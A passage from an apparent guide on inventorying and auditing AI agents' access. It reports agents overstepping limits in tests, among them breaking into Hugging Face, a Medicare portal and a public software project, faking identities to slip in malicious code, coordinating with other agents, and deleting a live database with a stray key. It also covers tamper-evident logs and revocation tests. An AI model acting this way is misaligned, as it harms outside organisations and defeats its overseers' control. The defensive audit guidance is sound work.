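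The internet connection was open, so no model had to break out of its environment. A test from inside the environment, as recommended earlier for listing network routes, should have revealed the open connection before the first run. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet routes among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Recording "no internet access" in an inventory only because one company had told the other so would have repeated the mistake.

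The models were also working from the same false information. Mythos 5 reasoned that if it were on the real internet, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. However, Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after recognising that the target was real, so accurate information wouldn't necessarily have stopped it.

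### Internet access used for something else

According to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connection on, and the agents could use it to download tools. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do without them.

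In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and files it had left behind.

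The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of these agents as they worked and hadn't explicitly told them not to use the internet in this way. It has found no resulting harm outside the test.

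An inventory would have listed the internet connection, and AISI would presumably have approved it, but the entry might have been too broad. Downloading a tool, opening an account and proposing a change to someone else's software all use the internet, but the task only required downloading. If AISI had listed these actions as separate permissions, it could have restricted the agents to approved download sites. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks.

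### The Medicare portal

Finer permissions would have been less useful in the Medicare incident. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to find information online about public spending on medicines. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

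The agent got past the portal's protections and read non-public material, including parts of the portal's program files and settings. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government believes no personal information was exposed.

A list of approved websites might well have included this portal, since it publishes the statistics that the agent was researching. The agent had a good reason to visit the portal but no permission to enter its internal files. OpenAI's inventory could have recorded that distinction, but only Services Australia could enforce it on the server. OpenAI's options were to make the agent treat a refusal of access as final, or to monitor what the agent did after a refusal.

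OpenAI neither discovered the breach nor reported it in time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the breach occurred on 18 June and that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, 54 days later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI then took another 30 days to notify Services Australia, which the company attributed to "validating and investigating the facts".

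The notice was an email to a public inbox for reporting security flaws. Documents released in November show that Services Australia's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia hadn't detected the breach on its own, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

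In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports his claim that the monitoring let OpenAI notify the New South Wales government of another case of unauthorised access within 48 hours. In November, the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to make AI companies report such incidents immediately, but its announcement gave no deadline and didn't define when a model is out of control.

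### What an inventory could have prevented

| Incident | Failure | Missing entry or control | Would an inventory have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A route nobody had listed | The package service's connections to the internet and to other agents | Possibly, if OpenAI had then removed those connections |
| Anthropic's tests | A listed route wrongly believed closed | A connection test from inside the environment | Probably, if it had required the test |
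| AISI's runs | Permitted access used for another purpose | Limits on which sites and actions the task allowed | Not by itself, but it might have prompted narrower access |
| Medicare portal | Permitted access used for another purpose | Monitoring of what the agent did after a refusal | Probably not |

These are judgements about what might have happened. None of the operators has published the inventory it had at the time, if it had one.

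The Hugging Face case also shows why it matters who reads the inventory. By the end of June, some OpenAI staff knew that agents were communicating through Artifactory and using it to reach other systems. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't appreciate this when they dealt with the outage in July. If the inventory had included a record for Artifactory with a named owner, staff could have added the message board and the internet access to that record in May. Someone would then have had to decide whether testing could continue with those two connections in place.

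A full list of possible routes can be too long to be useful, so an analyst would have to concentrate on services that many agents share and that can connect to the outside. OpenAI recommends protecting each boundary with several independent controls, so that one undiscovered flaw isn't enough to get through it.

An inventory also can't list credentials that strangers have left in public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found 14 valid user credentials in one public dataset. OpenAI hadn't issued these credentials and had no practical way to revoke them, although it could have blocked the agents from reaching the sites that accepted them.

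### How far do these cases apply to businesses?

These agents differed in several ways from those a business would normally deploy. In three of the four incidents, their task was to break into a computer system, and the operators had disabled safeguards to see how well they could do it. OpenAI had trained the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face to be highly persistent. It also let some agents work on a problem for far longer than its commercial products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

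After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its ExploitGym task. When the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial coding agent, the rate fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and METR's investigation didn't cover them. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. AISI has found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

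The Medicare incident is the closest to ordinary business use. A filter for hacking requests would probably not catch a request to research spending on medicines, which resembles the cloud-cost agent's instruction to find out why spending rose. But the Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that a commercial agent would have done the same.

OpenAI's technical report describes two other agents in training that had harmless tasks. One had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open without internet access, so it tried and failed to break into Artifactory to get them. The other had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website, but the site didn't let it set the time. It discovered that its browser had full control of the machine and used that control to change the time. An inventory of the machine would have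 shown that the browser had privileges it didn't need.

In all three cases, the agent had an ordinary goal, hit an obstacle and looked for a way around it. Business agents hit obstacles constantly, and limiting their access carefully will create more. Yang and colleagues found a milder form of this behaviour in commercial models, which often switched to more powerful tools after ordinary ones failed.

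The incidents don't provide a failure rate that a business could use. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten out of 122 are about one in 12. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, but AISI counted any action outside the test's limits and had given every agent internet access. Some of AISI's runs also influenced one another through accounts that earlier agents left behind. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's analysis, reasonably argues that the first two disclosures didn't establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

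Outsiders have confirmed some of the basic facts. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew the cause, Services Australia verified the flaw in its portal, and GitHub, which hosts the software project that AISI's agent targeted, confirmed that agents had broken its terms of service. These confirmations make it hard to believe that the developers' disclosures were a publicity stunt, as some commentators suspect, according to Pinsent Masons. But the explanations and most of the figures come from the organisations that ran the agents.

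METR's investigation is the main exception, and it was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives a longer official period, starting on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later, so the account of the warnings in May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR accepted no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models. It also let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report, though it says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

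There may be other incidents that nobody has disclosed. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that Australia has so far let companies decide whether to publish such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic also found the Medicare and Irregular incidents only by searching old records, which a business can't do if it never kept them.

A business can test how its own agent reacts to a refusal without waiting for better statistics. It can put the cloud-cost agent in a separate environment, give it an investigation that requires a document it isn't allowed to open, and leave an unused test key in a configuration file. The agent should report that it couldn't read the document. If it tries the key instead, the business has found the problem before giving the agent access to real systems.

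## What should an audit of the agent's access check, and when?

A test before deployment shows how the cloud-cost agent behaves with the access it has that day. Over the following months the company will add tools, approve requests and connect new systems, so it also has to audit the agent's access. An audit compares the four sets of (action, system) pairs: granted, reachable, needed and used access.

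The auditor can look up granted access in the systems that issue the credentials, reachable access in the inventory, and used access in the logs. No system records what access the agent needs, so somebody has to judge that task by task.

| Mismatch | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable but not granted | A forgotten key, or an indirect route through another system | Close the route or formally approve it |
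| Granted but not reachable | A blocked network route or an expired credential | Remove the permission, since it would work again if somebody reopened the route |
| Granted but not needed | A copied role, or a leftover from an earlier task | Remove the permission |
| Needed but not granted | A limit that is too tight, or a new kind of task | Decide whether to grant it, and check whether the agent found a way around the refusal |
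| Used but not needed | A poor choice of tool, or a planted instruction | Examine the task, then narrow or remove the permission |
| Used but not granted | The agent acted with somebody else's authority | Treat it as a security incident |

An agent can only use access it can reach, so if the logs contain a pair that is missing from the inventory's reachable access, the inventory is wrong. The auditor should then look for other systems that the inventory missed for the same reason.

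To judge what the agent needed, the auditor can sample finished tasks and ask someone who knows the systems which permissions each task required. The sample should include every task in which the agent changed something or read sensitive data, plus a random selection of the rest. If people disagree about a permission, the company can repeat the task without it in a separate environment. If the agent still finishes the work, it didn't need the permission. A failure proves less, because the agent might succeed by another route the next time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that agents may act differently even when their prompts appear identical.

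### 120 permissions granted, 30 used

For the invoice agent, long disuse is good evidence that a permission can be removed. At 60 invoices a day, the agent handles 3,780 in a quarter with 63 working days. If one invoice in a thousand required a permission, the chance of it going unused all quarter would be only about 2% (0.999^3780). The company should still check for annual jobs before removing anything.

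The cloud-cost agent might complete 12 investigations in the same quarter. A permission that one investigation in ten requires would have a 28% chance (0.9^12) of going unused, so a quarter of disuse is weak evidence that the next investigation won't need it.

Suppose an audit finds that the cloud-cost agent has used 30 of its 120 permissions, so 75% (90/120) are unused. Before deciding whether to remove all 90, the auditor examines each permission and sorts them as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

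| Group | Number | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used and justified | 22 | (read, billing data) | Keep |
| Used, but broader than the tasks required | 6 | (read, all repositories) | Replace with a narrower permission |
| Used for something outside the task | 2 | (read, customer database) | Remove and investigate |
| Unused, with no plausible purpose | 48 | (edit, staff directory) | Remove |
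| Unused, but a later investigation may need it | 37 | (read, network settings) | Withdraw now and issue on request |
| Unused, but needed at short notice | 5 | (read, outage alerts) | Keep |

After the audit, the agent holds 33 permissions: the 22 justified ones, six narrower replacements and the five for use at short notice. Removing everything unused would have left a worse set of 30, because it would have included eight that are too broad or unjustified and lacked the five for use at short notice.

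An agent with 75% of its permissions unused might need none of those unused permissions, or it might need all of them for rare emergencies. The percentage also depends on how finely the company divides permissions. If the agent has opened three of the 140 repositories covered by a single permission, splitting that permission into one per repository raises the unused share from 75% to 88% (227/259) without changing what the agent can reach.

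A falling share of unused permissions doesn't necessarily mean less danger either. The company could remove 80 harmless read permissions and cut the share to 25% (10/40), while the ten still unused include permission to delete backups. The percentage can show that something needs attention, but it shouldn't be a target.

### What the log should contain

An auditor who finds a suspicious action has to work out who or what caused it, under whose authority, and what effect it had. The entry below is an example record of the cloud-cost agent reading the cloud provider's contract.

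| Field | Entry | What an auditor couldn't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Cloud-cost agent, release 14, with the versions of its model and instructions | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Person or system represented | Maria Lind | Whose request the agent was carrying out |
| Task | Task 2081: check whether the provider raised its prices | Whether the action served the task |
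| Credential | Identifier of a 20-minute token, but not the token itself | What to revoke, and where else the agent used it |
| Tool | Contract-database connector, version 3.2 | Whether the tool had changed since its last review |
| Arguments | Read document C-118 | Whether the agent opened the right document |
| Data touched | One contract, including confidential discounts | What the agent could later leak |
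| Approval | Head of purchasing, 10:14, for this document only | Whether the agent stayed within the approval |
| Result | Read completed at 10:16; nothing changed | Whether the attempt succeeded |

OpenAI gives a similar list as the minimum to collect, and adds the policy that applied at the time. Its guide says the information comes from three sources. The gateway that checks requests shows which action the agent attempted and with what authority, monitoring software on the machine shows the state of the agent's environment, and the runtime can help explain the purpose. The company needs to put the same task identifier in the records from all three, or the auditor will have to match entries by time, which is unreliable when several agents work at once.

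The log should include refused requests as well as successful ones. An auditor can then tell which unsafe attempts were blocked and which took effect, and can find permissions the agent needed but lacked.

Published guidance differs on how much else to keep. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring everything the agent does internally, including its reasoning and use of memory, though they acknowledge that these logs become very large and repetitive. OpenAI argues that useful evidence doesn't require collecting content indiscriminately, and that prompts and documents can create privacy obligations. The company could reasonably keep the fields above for a long time, and the full text of prompts and documents for a shorter period in a store that few people can open. The cloud-cost agent reads monitoring logs as part of its job, so it can see any key or confidential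 price recorded in them.

### Making changes to the log detectable

A log is poor evidence if the agent, or an intruder using the agent, can edit it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

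Besides denying agents write access to logs, the agencies recommend holding any request to delete records until a person has approved it. Neither measure helps if an intruder obtains an administrator's rights, so the company also needs tamper-evident storage, which makes changes detectable. A common method is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on every entry before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(fingerprint of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

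H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string, or fingerprint, so that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint. If somebody alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the 9,500 after it.

An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint. The company can guard against this by regularly copying the latest fingerprint to a separate system that the log's administrators can't change. If it does so every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour's entries without causing a mismatch.

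To find actions missing from a log, the auditor has to compare it with an independent log, because a chain of fingerprints covers only the actions that were recorded. If the contract database recorded 14 reads by the agent and the agent's runtime recorded 13, one read either bypassed the runtime or is missing from its log.

### Why a stated reason isn't proof of purpose

Many agents write a short explanation before each action, but it may be an incomplete or wrong account of why the agent acted. A planted instruction can also shape it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions or concealed their intentions, and they recommend software that flags discrepancies between what an agent states and what it does.

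If the cloud-cost agent writes that it is looking for duplicate backups, but the arguments in the log show that it opened a backup and read customers' names, the auditor has found a problem without needing to know the agent's motive. It is harder to judge an action that matches its explanation, because an agent looking for duplicates and an agent looking for customer data might both list the backups first and give the same explanation. A matching explanation is therefore only weak evidence that an action was legitimate, and the auditor still has to ask whether the task justified it.

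Companies already find it difficult to understand why simpler programs act as they do. In a March survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, Delinea (2026) found that 80% couldn't always understand why a non-human identity had performed a privileged action. Non-human identities include ordinary service accounts as well as agents.

### How a procurement agent's logs could look legitimate

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use a hypothetical procurement agent to show what happens when an organisation reviews permissions only at deployment. The organisation lets the agent manage purchase approvals and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

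An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and gains the use of the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm. The logs look legitimate because the payments come from a trusted agent using permissions the organisation granted.

An audit based on use would make matters worse. Before the attack, the agent might not have been using its permission to change contracts, and an auditor could have suggested removing it. Once the attacker starts using it, a rule that removes only unused permissions would keep it.

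The agencies recommend checking authorisation again at each request, which stops a service from relying on an old decision to allow access after circumstances have changed. In the procurement case, though, a fresh check would give the same result because the permission itself is too broad, so somebody has to review the permission as well.

Fuller logs would help more. If every payment has to refer to a task, the auditor can look for payments without a matching purchase request. A careful attacker might invent a request too, so the auditor should also check some payments against evidence the agent can't create, such as a delivery that warehouse staff confirmed or a contract change the department head remembers requesting.

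### Changes that should trigger a review

Access reviews rely on each person having a job function and each service account having a defined workload, according to an article in The Hacker News that promotes a security product. Organisations traditionally review access when an employee joins, changes jobs or leaves. An open-ended agent can start doing very different work without any such event, so the company should review its access when the agent or its surroundings change.

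| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| New tool, or a new action in an existing tool | New reachable systems and forbidden combinations |
| New model or model version | Whether the agent uses different permissions on tasks it has done before |
| New goal | Which permissions served only the old goal |
| New data source | How sensitive the data is, and whether outsiders can write to it |
| New sub-agent | Its credentials, memory and owner, and what it can do together with the main agent |
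| New owner | Whether the new owner accepts responsibility for each permission |
| Expired task | Whether any credentials, saved data or scheduled jobs remain |
| Unexpected denial | Whether the limit is wrong, the agent has left its task, or somebody has manipulated it |

OpenAI recommends reassessing agents when they gain tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment. The *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a template for security managers, has one column for the events that reopen a decision about how independently an AI system may act and another for the person accountable for its actions. Listing these events at deployment is sensible because people are more willing to agree to a review before anyone depends on the agent.

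The company should review the agent's access when it switches to a new model, because the new model may choose different tools even if the granted and reachable permissions stay the same. The company can rerun about 20 old tasks in a separate environment and compare which permissions the agent uses with each model.

An audit at the end of a project is easy to overlook because nothing goes wrong that day. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that organisations had paused, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of those pilots had live credentials that nobody cleaned up, though it doesn't give a figure for "many". Among finance leaders surveyed in October, Delinea (2026) found that a "sizable share" of organisations had agents that kept running after the person who deployed them had left. An employee's departure is therefore still a reason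 to find a new owner for their agents or switch them off.

Event-based reviews get missed when nobody realizes that an event affects the agent, as can happen when an engineer extends the build pipeline's access, so the company also needs scheduled reviews. Every three months would be a reasonable starting point for an agent that can change systems or read sensitive data, although no study in this area has compared different intervals. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend periodically comparing the register of agents with those running, which would also catch agents that someone forgot to register.

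### Testing reach and revocation

Records can contain the same error for years, so part of the audit should test the agent's access directly. To check which systems the agent can reach, the company repeats the connection tests it used for the inventory, from inside the agent's environment and with the agent's current credentials. It sends harmless requests to systems that should be reachable and to several that shouldn't. If a request succeeds unexpectedly, the agent has a route that is missing from the inventory.

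Revocation needs its own test because withdrawing access means both stopping the task and cancelling its credentials. OpenAI explains that doing one does not necessarily accomplish the other. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, some organisations can revoke credentials at once but need more time to end the agent's session.

The company can test both operations with a harmless task in a separate environment:

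1. Start a long task that uses several services, a sub-agent and a job scheduled for later.
2. Withdraw the agent's credential and note the time.
3. Keep sending harmless requests to each service, and record when each one begins to refuse them.
4. Check whether the original session, the sub-agent and the scheduled job are still running.
5. End the session, then check that the runtime can't restart it or obtain a new credential.

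Suppose one service accepts tokens until they expire after an hour, and the agent makes 30 requests a minute. The agent could send up to 1,800 more requests after the company believed it had cut off access. The company could shorten the life of its tokens, or make the service check for revocation before each request.

Even fast revocation can be too late. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* describes an April incident at a company called PocketOS. A coding agent in a test environment had a problem with its credentials, found an unrelated key, and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. An earlier audit could have helped by finding that the agent could reach a key its task didn't require.

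Few organisations seem to combine the two operations. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports more results from Baron's survey for the Cloud Security Alliance. The most common way to manage an agent's risk was disabling identities or revoking tokens (49%), followed by shutting down the environment where the agent runs (42%). Unless different people answered the two questions, at most 42% can be doing both. The survey doesn't show how many have tested either one.

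### What companies report about their own audits

The largest recent survey, which Delinea (2026) published on 29 September, covers both policy and enforcement. The respondents were 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 employees outside IT, working in eight countries at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. Delinea sells access-control software, including for AI agents, so it benefits if companies believe their present controls are inadequate.

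Nearly all the IT leaders (99.7%) said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may access, but only about half said it checked access against that policy in real time. 36% could always trace access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it, and 42% had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. 55% took at least a day to notice the last time an agent went outside its scope.

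Of the IT leaders surveyed, 87% reported that an AI tool or agent had gone beyond its scope in the past year. According to Clubic, about three-quarters of these cases were confirmed and the rest were suspected. The confirmed cases would be roughly 65% of all respondents.

It isn't clear what respondents were counting. Delinea's press release describes access to sensitive data "beyond its intended scope", while Help Net Security describes access beyond what the task required. An agent that opens a permitted file it doesn't need fits the second description but perhaps not the first. The press release doesn't include the survey questions, so the 87% could reflect agents exceeding their permissions, permissions that were too broad, or both.

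Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported on 22 October a different survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, from the security company Illumio. In that survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Some of the difference may come from organisations that can audit most actions but not all.

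Illumio also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which put it last. Some of the others may also define this, since respondents could name only two controls. To explain the result, Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio says that companies find it hard to specify a new agent's permissions and intend to tighten them later, "but that day rarely comes". His explanation fits what happens with human roles, but the survey question doesn't test it.

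SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a smaller survey that shows the same gap between general confidence and specific practice. The research firm EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents.

| | Delinea | Illumio, in Zorz | Cequence Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and security respondents | 2,254 | 1,100 | 202 |
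| General claim | 99.7% have a formal policy | 84% have visibility into AI access | 94% are confident their agents don't have excess access |
| Specific practice | 51% check access in real time | 49% can see and audit every action | 33% grant agents least-privilege access |

In all three surveys, far fewer companies report a specific control than a general one. The surveys are less useful for estimating how common any problem is. Their results also depend on how the question is worded. For example, 69% of Baron's respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's action, but only 36% of Delinea's could always trace an access to whoever authorised it.

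Respondents can also report only what they know about. A company with poor logs may report few violations because it misses them, and figures on how quickly companies noticed violations leave out the ones nobody noticed. In a survey by Rubrik Zero Labs, 80% of leaders claimed complete or strong oversight of their agents, and Rubrik itself called these figures "undoubtedly high". Delinea's October survey of 1,000 finance leaders offers a partial check. In that survey, 95% were confident that their access controls would withstand an external audit, but 26% had audit findings about access that recurred in consecutive years. These answers are also self-reported and cover access in general, but respondents are less likely to be wrong about past audit findings than about their own readiness.

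Reviewing actions afterwards seems less common than approving them in advance. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and managers, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI-generated actions beforehand, while 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards.

A company can test whether its agent's actions are traceable by choosing 20 logged actions at random and asking someone who wasn't involved to trace each one to a task, an approver and a result. If that person fails on five, the company will have learned more than it would from a questionnaire. Tracing all 20 wouldn't prove that every action is traceable, since there is about a 5% chance of that result even if 14% of all actions are untraceable (0.86^20).

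### Legal duties

According to Clubic, the EU's AI Act will from December 2027 require audits of actions taken by AI. Clubic doesn't cite an article of the Act or specify which systems and companies the requirement would cover, so its report doesn't establish that the cloud-cost agent or the invoice agent is subject to it.

Nandakumara, a security executive quoted by Zorz, similarly claims that the UK's senior managers regime and Australia's financial regulator, APRA, both expect a named person to be accountable for the outcomes of AI. This claim summarizes rules for financial firms and concerns accountability rather than what a log must contain. The recommendations from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners aren't legal requirements, and the agencies tell readers not to treat their guidance as legal advice.

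None of these sources confirms a specific logging or audit duty for either agent. Whether one applies may depend on what the agent does, the data it handles and the country where it is used. The company should have a lawyer check the legislation itself before it decides how long to keep its logs, since it can't recover deleted records.
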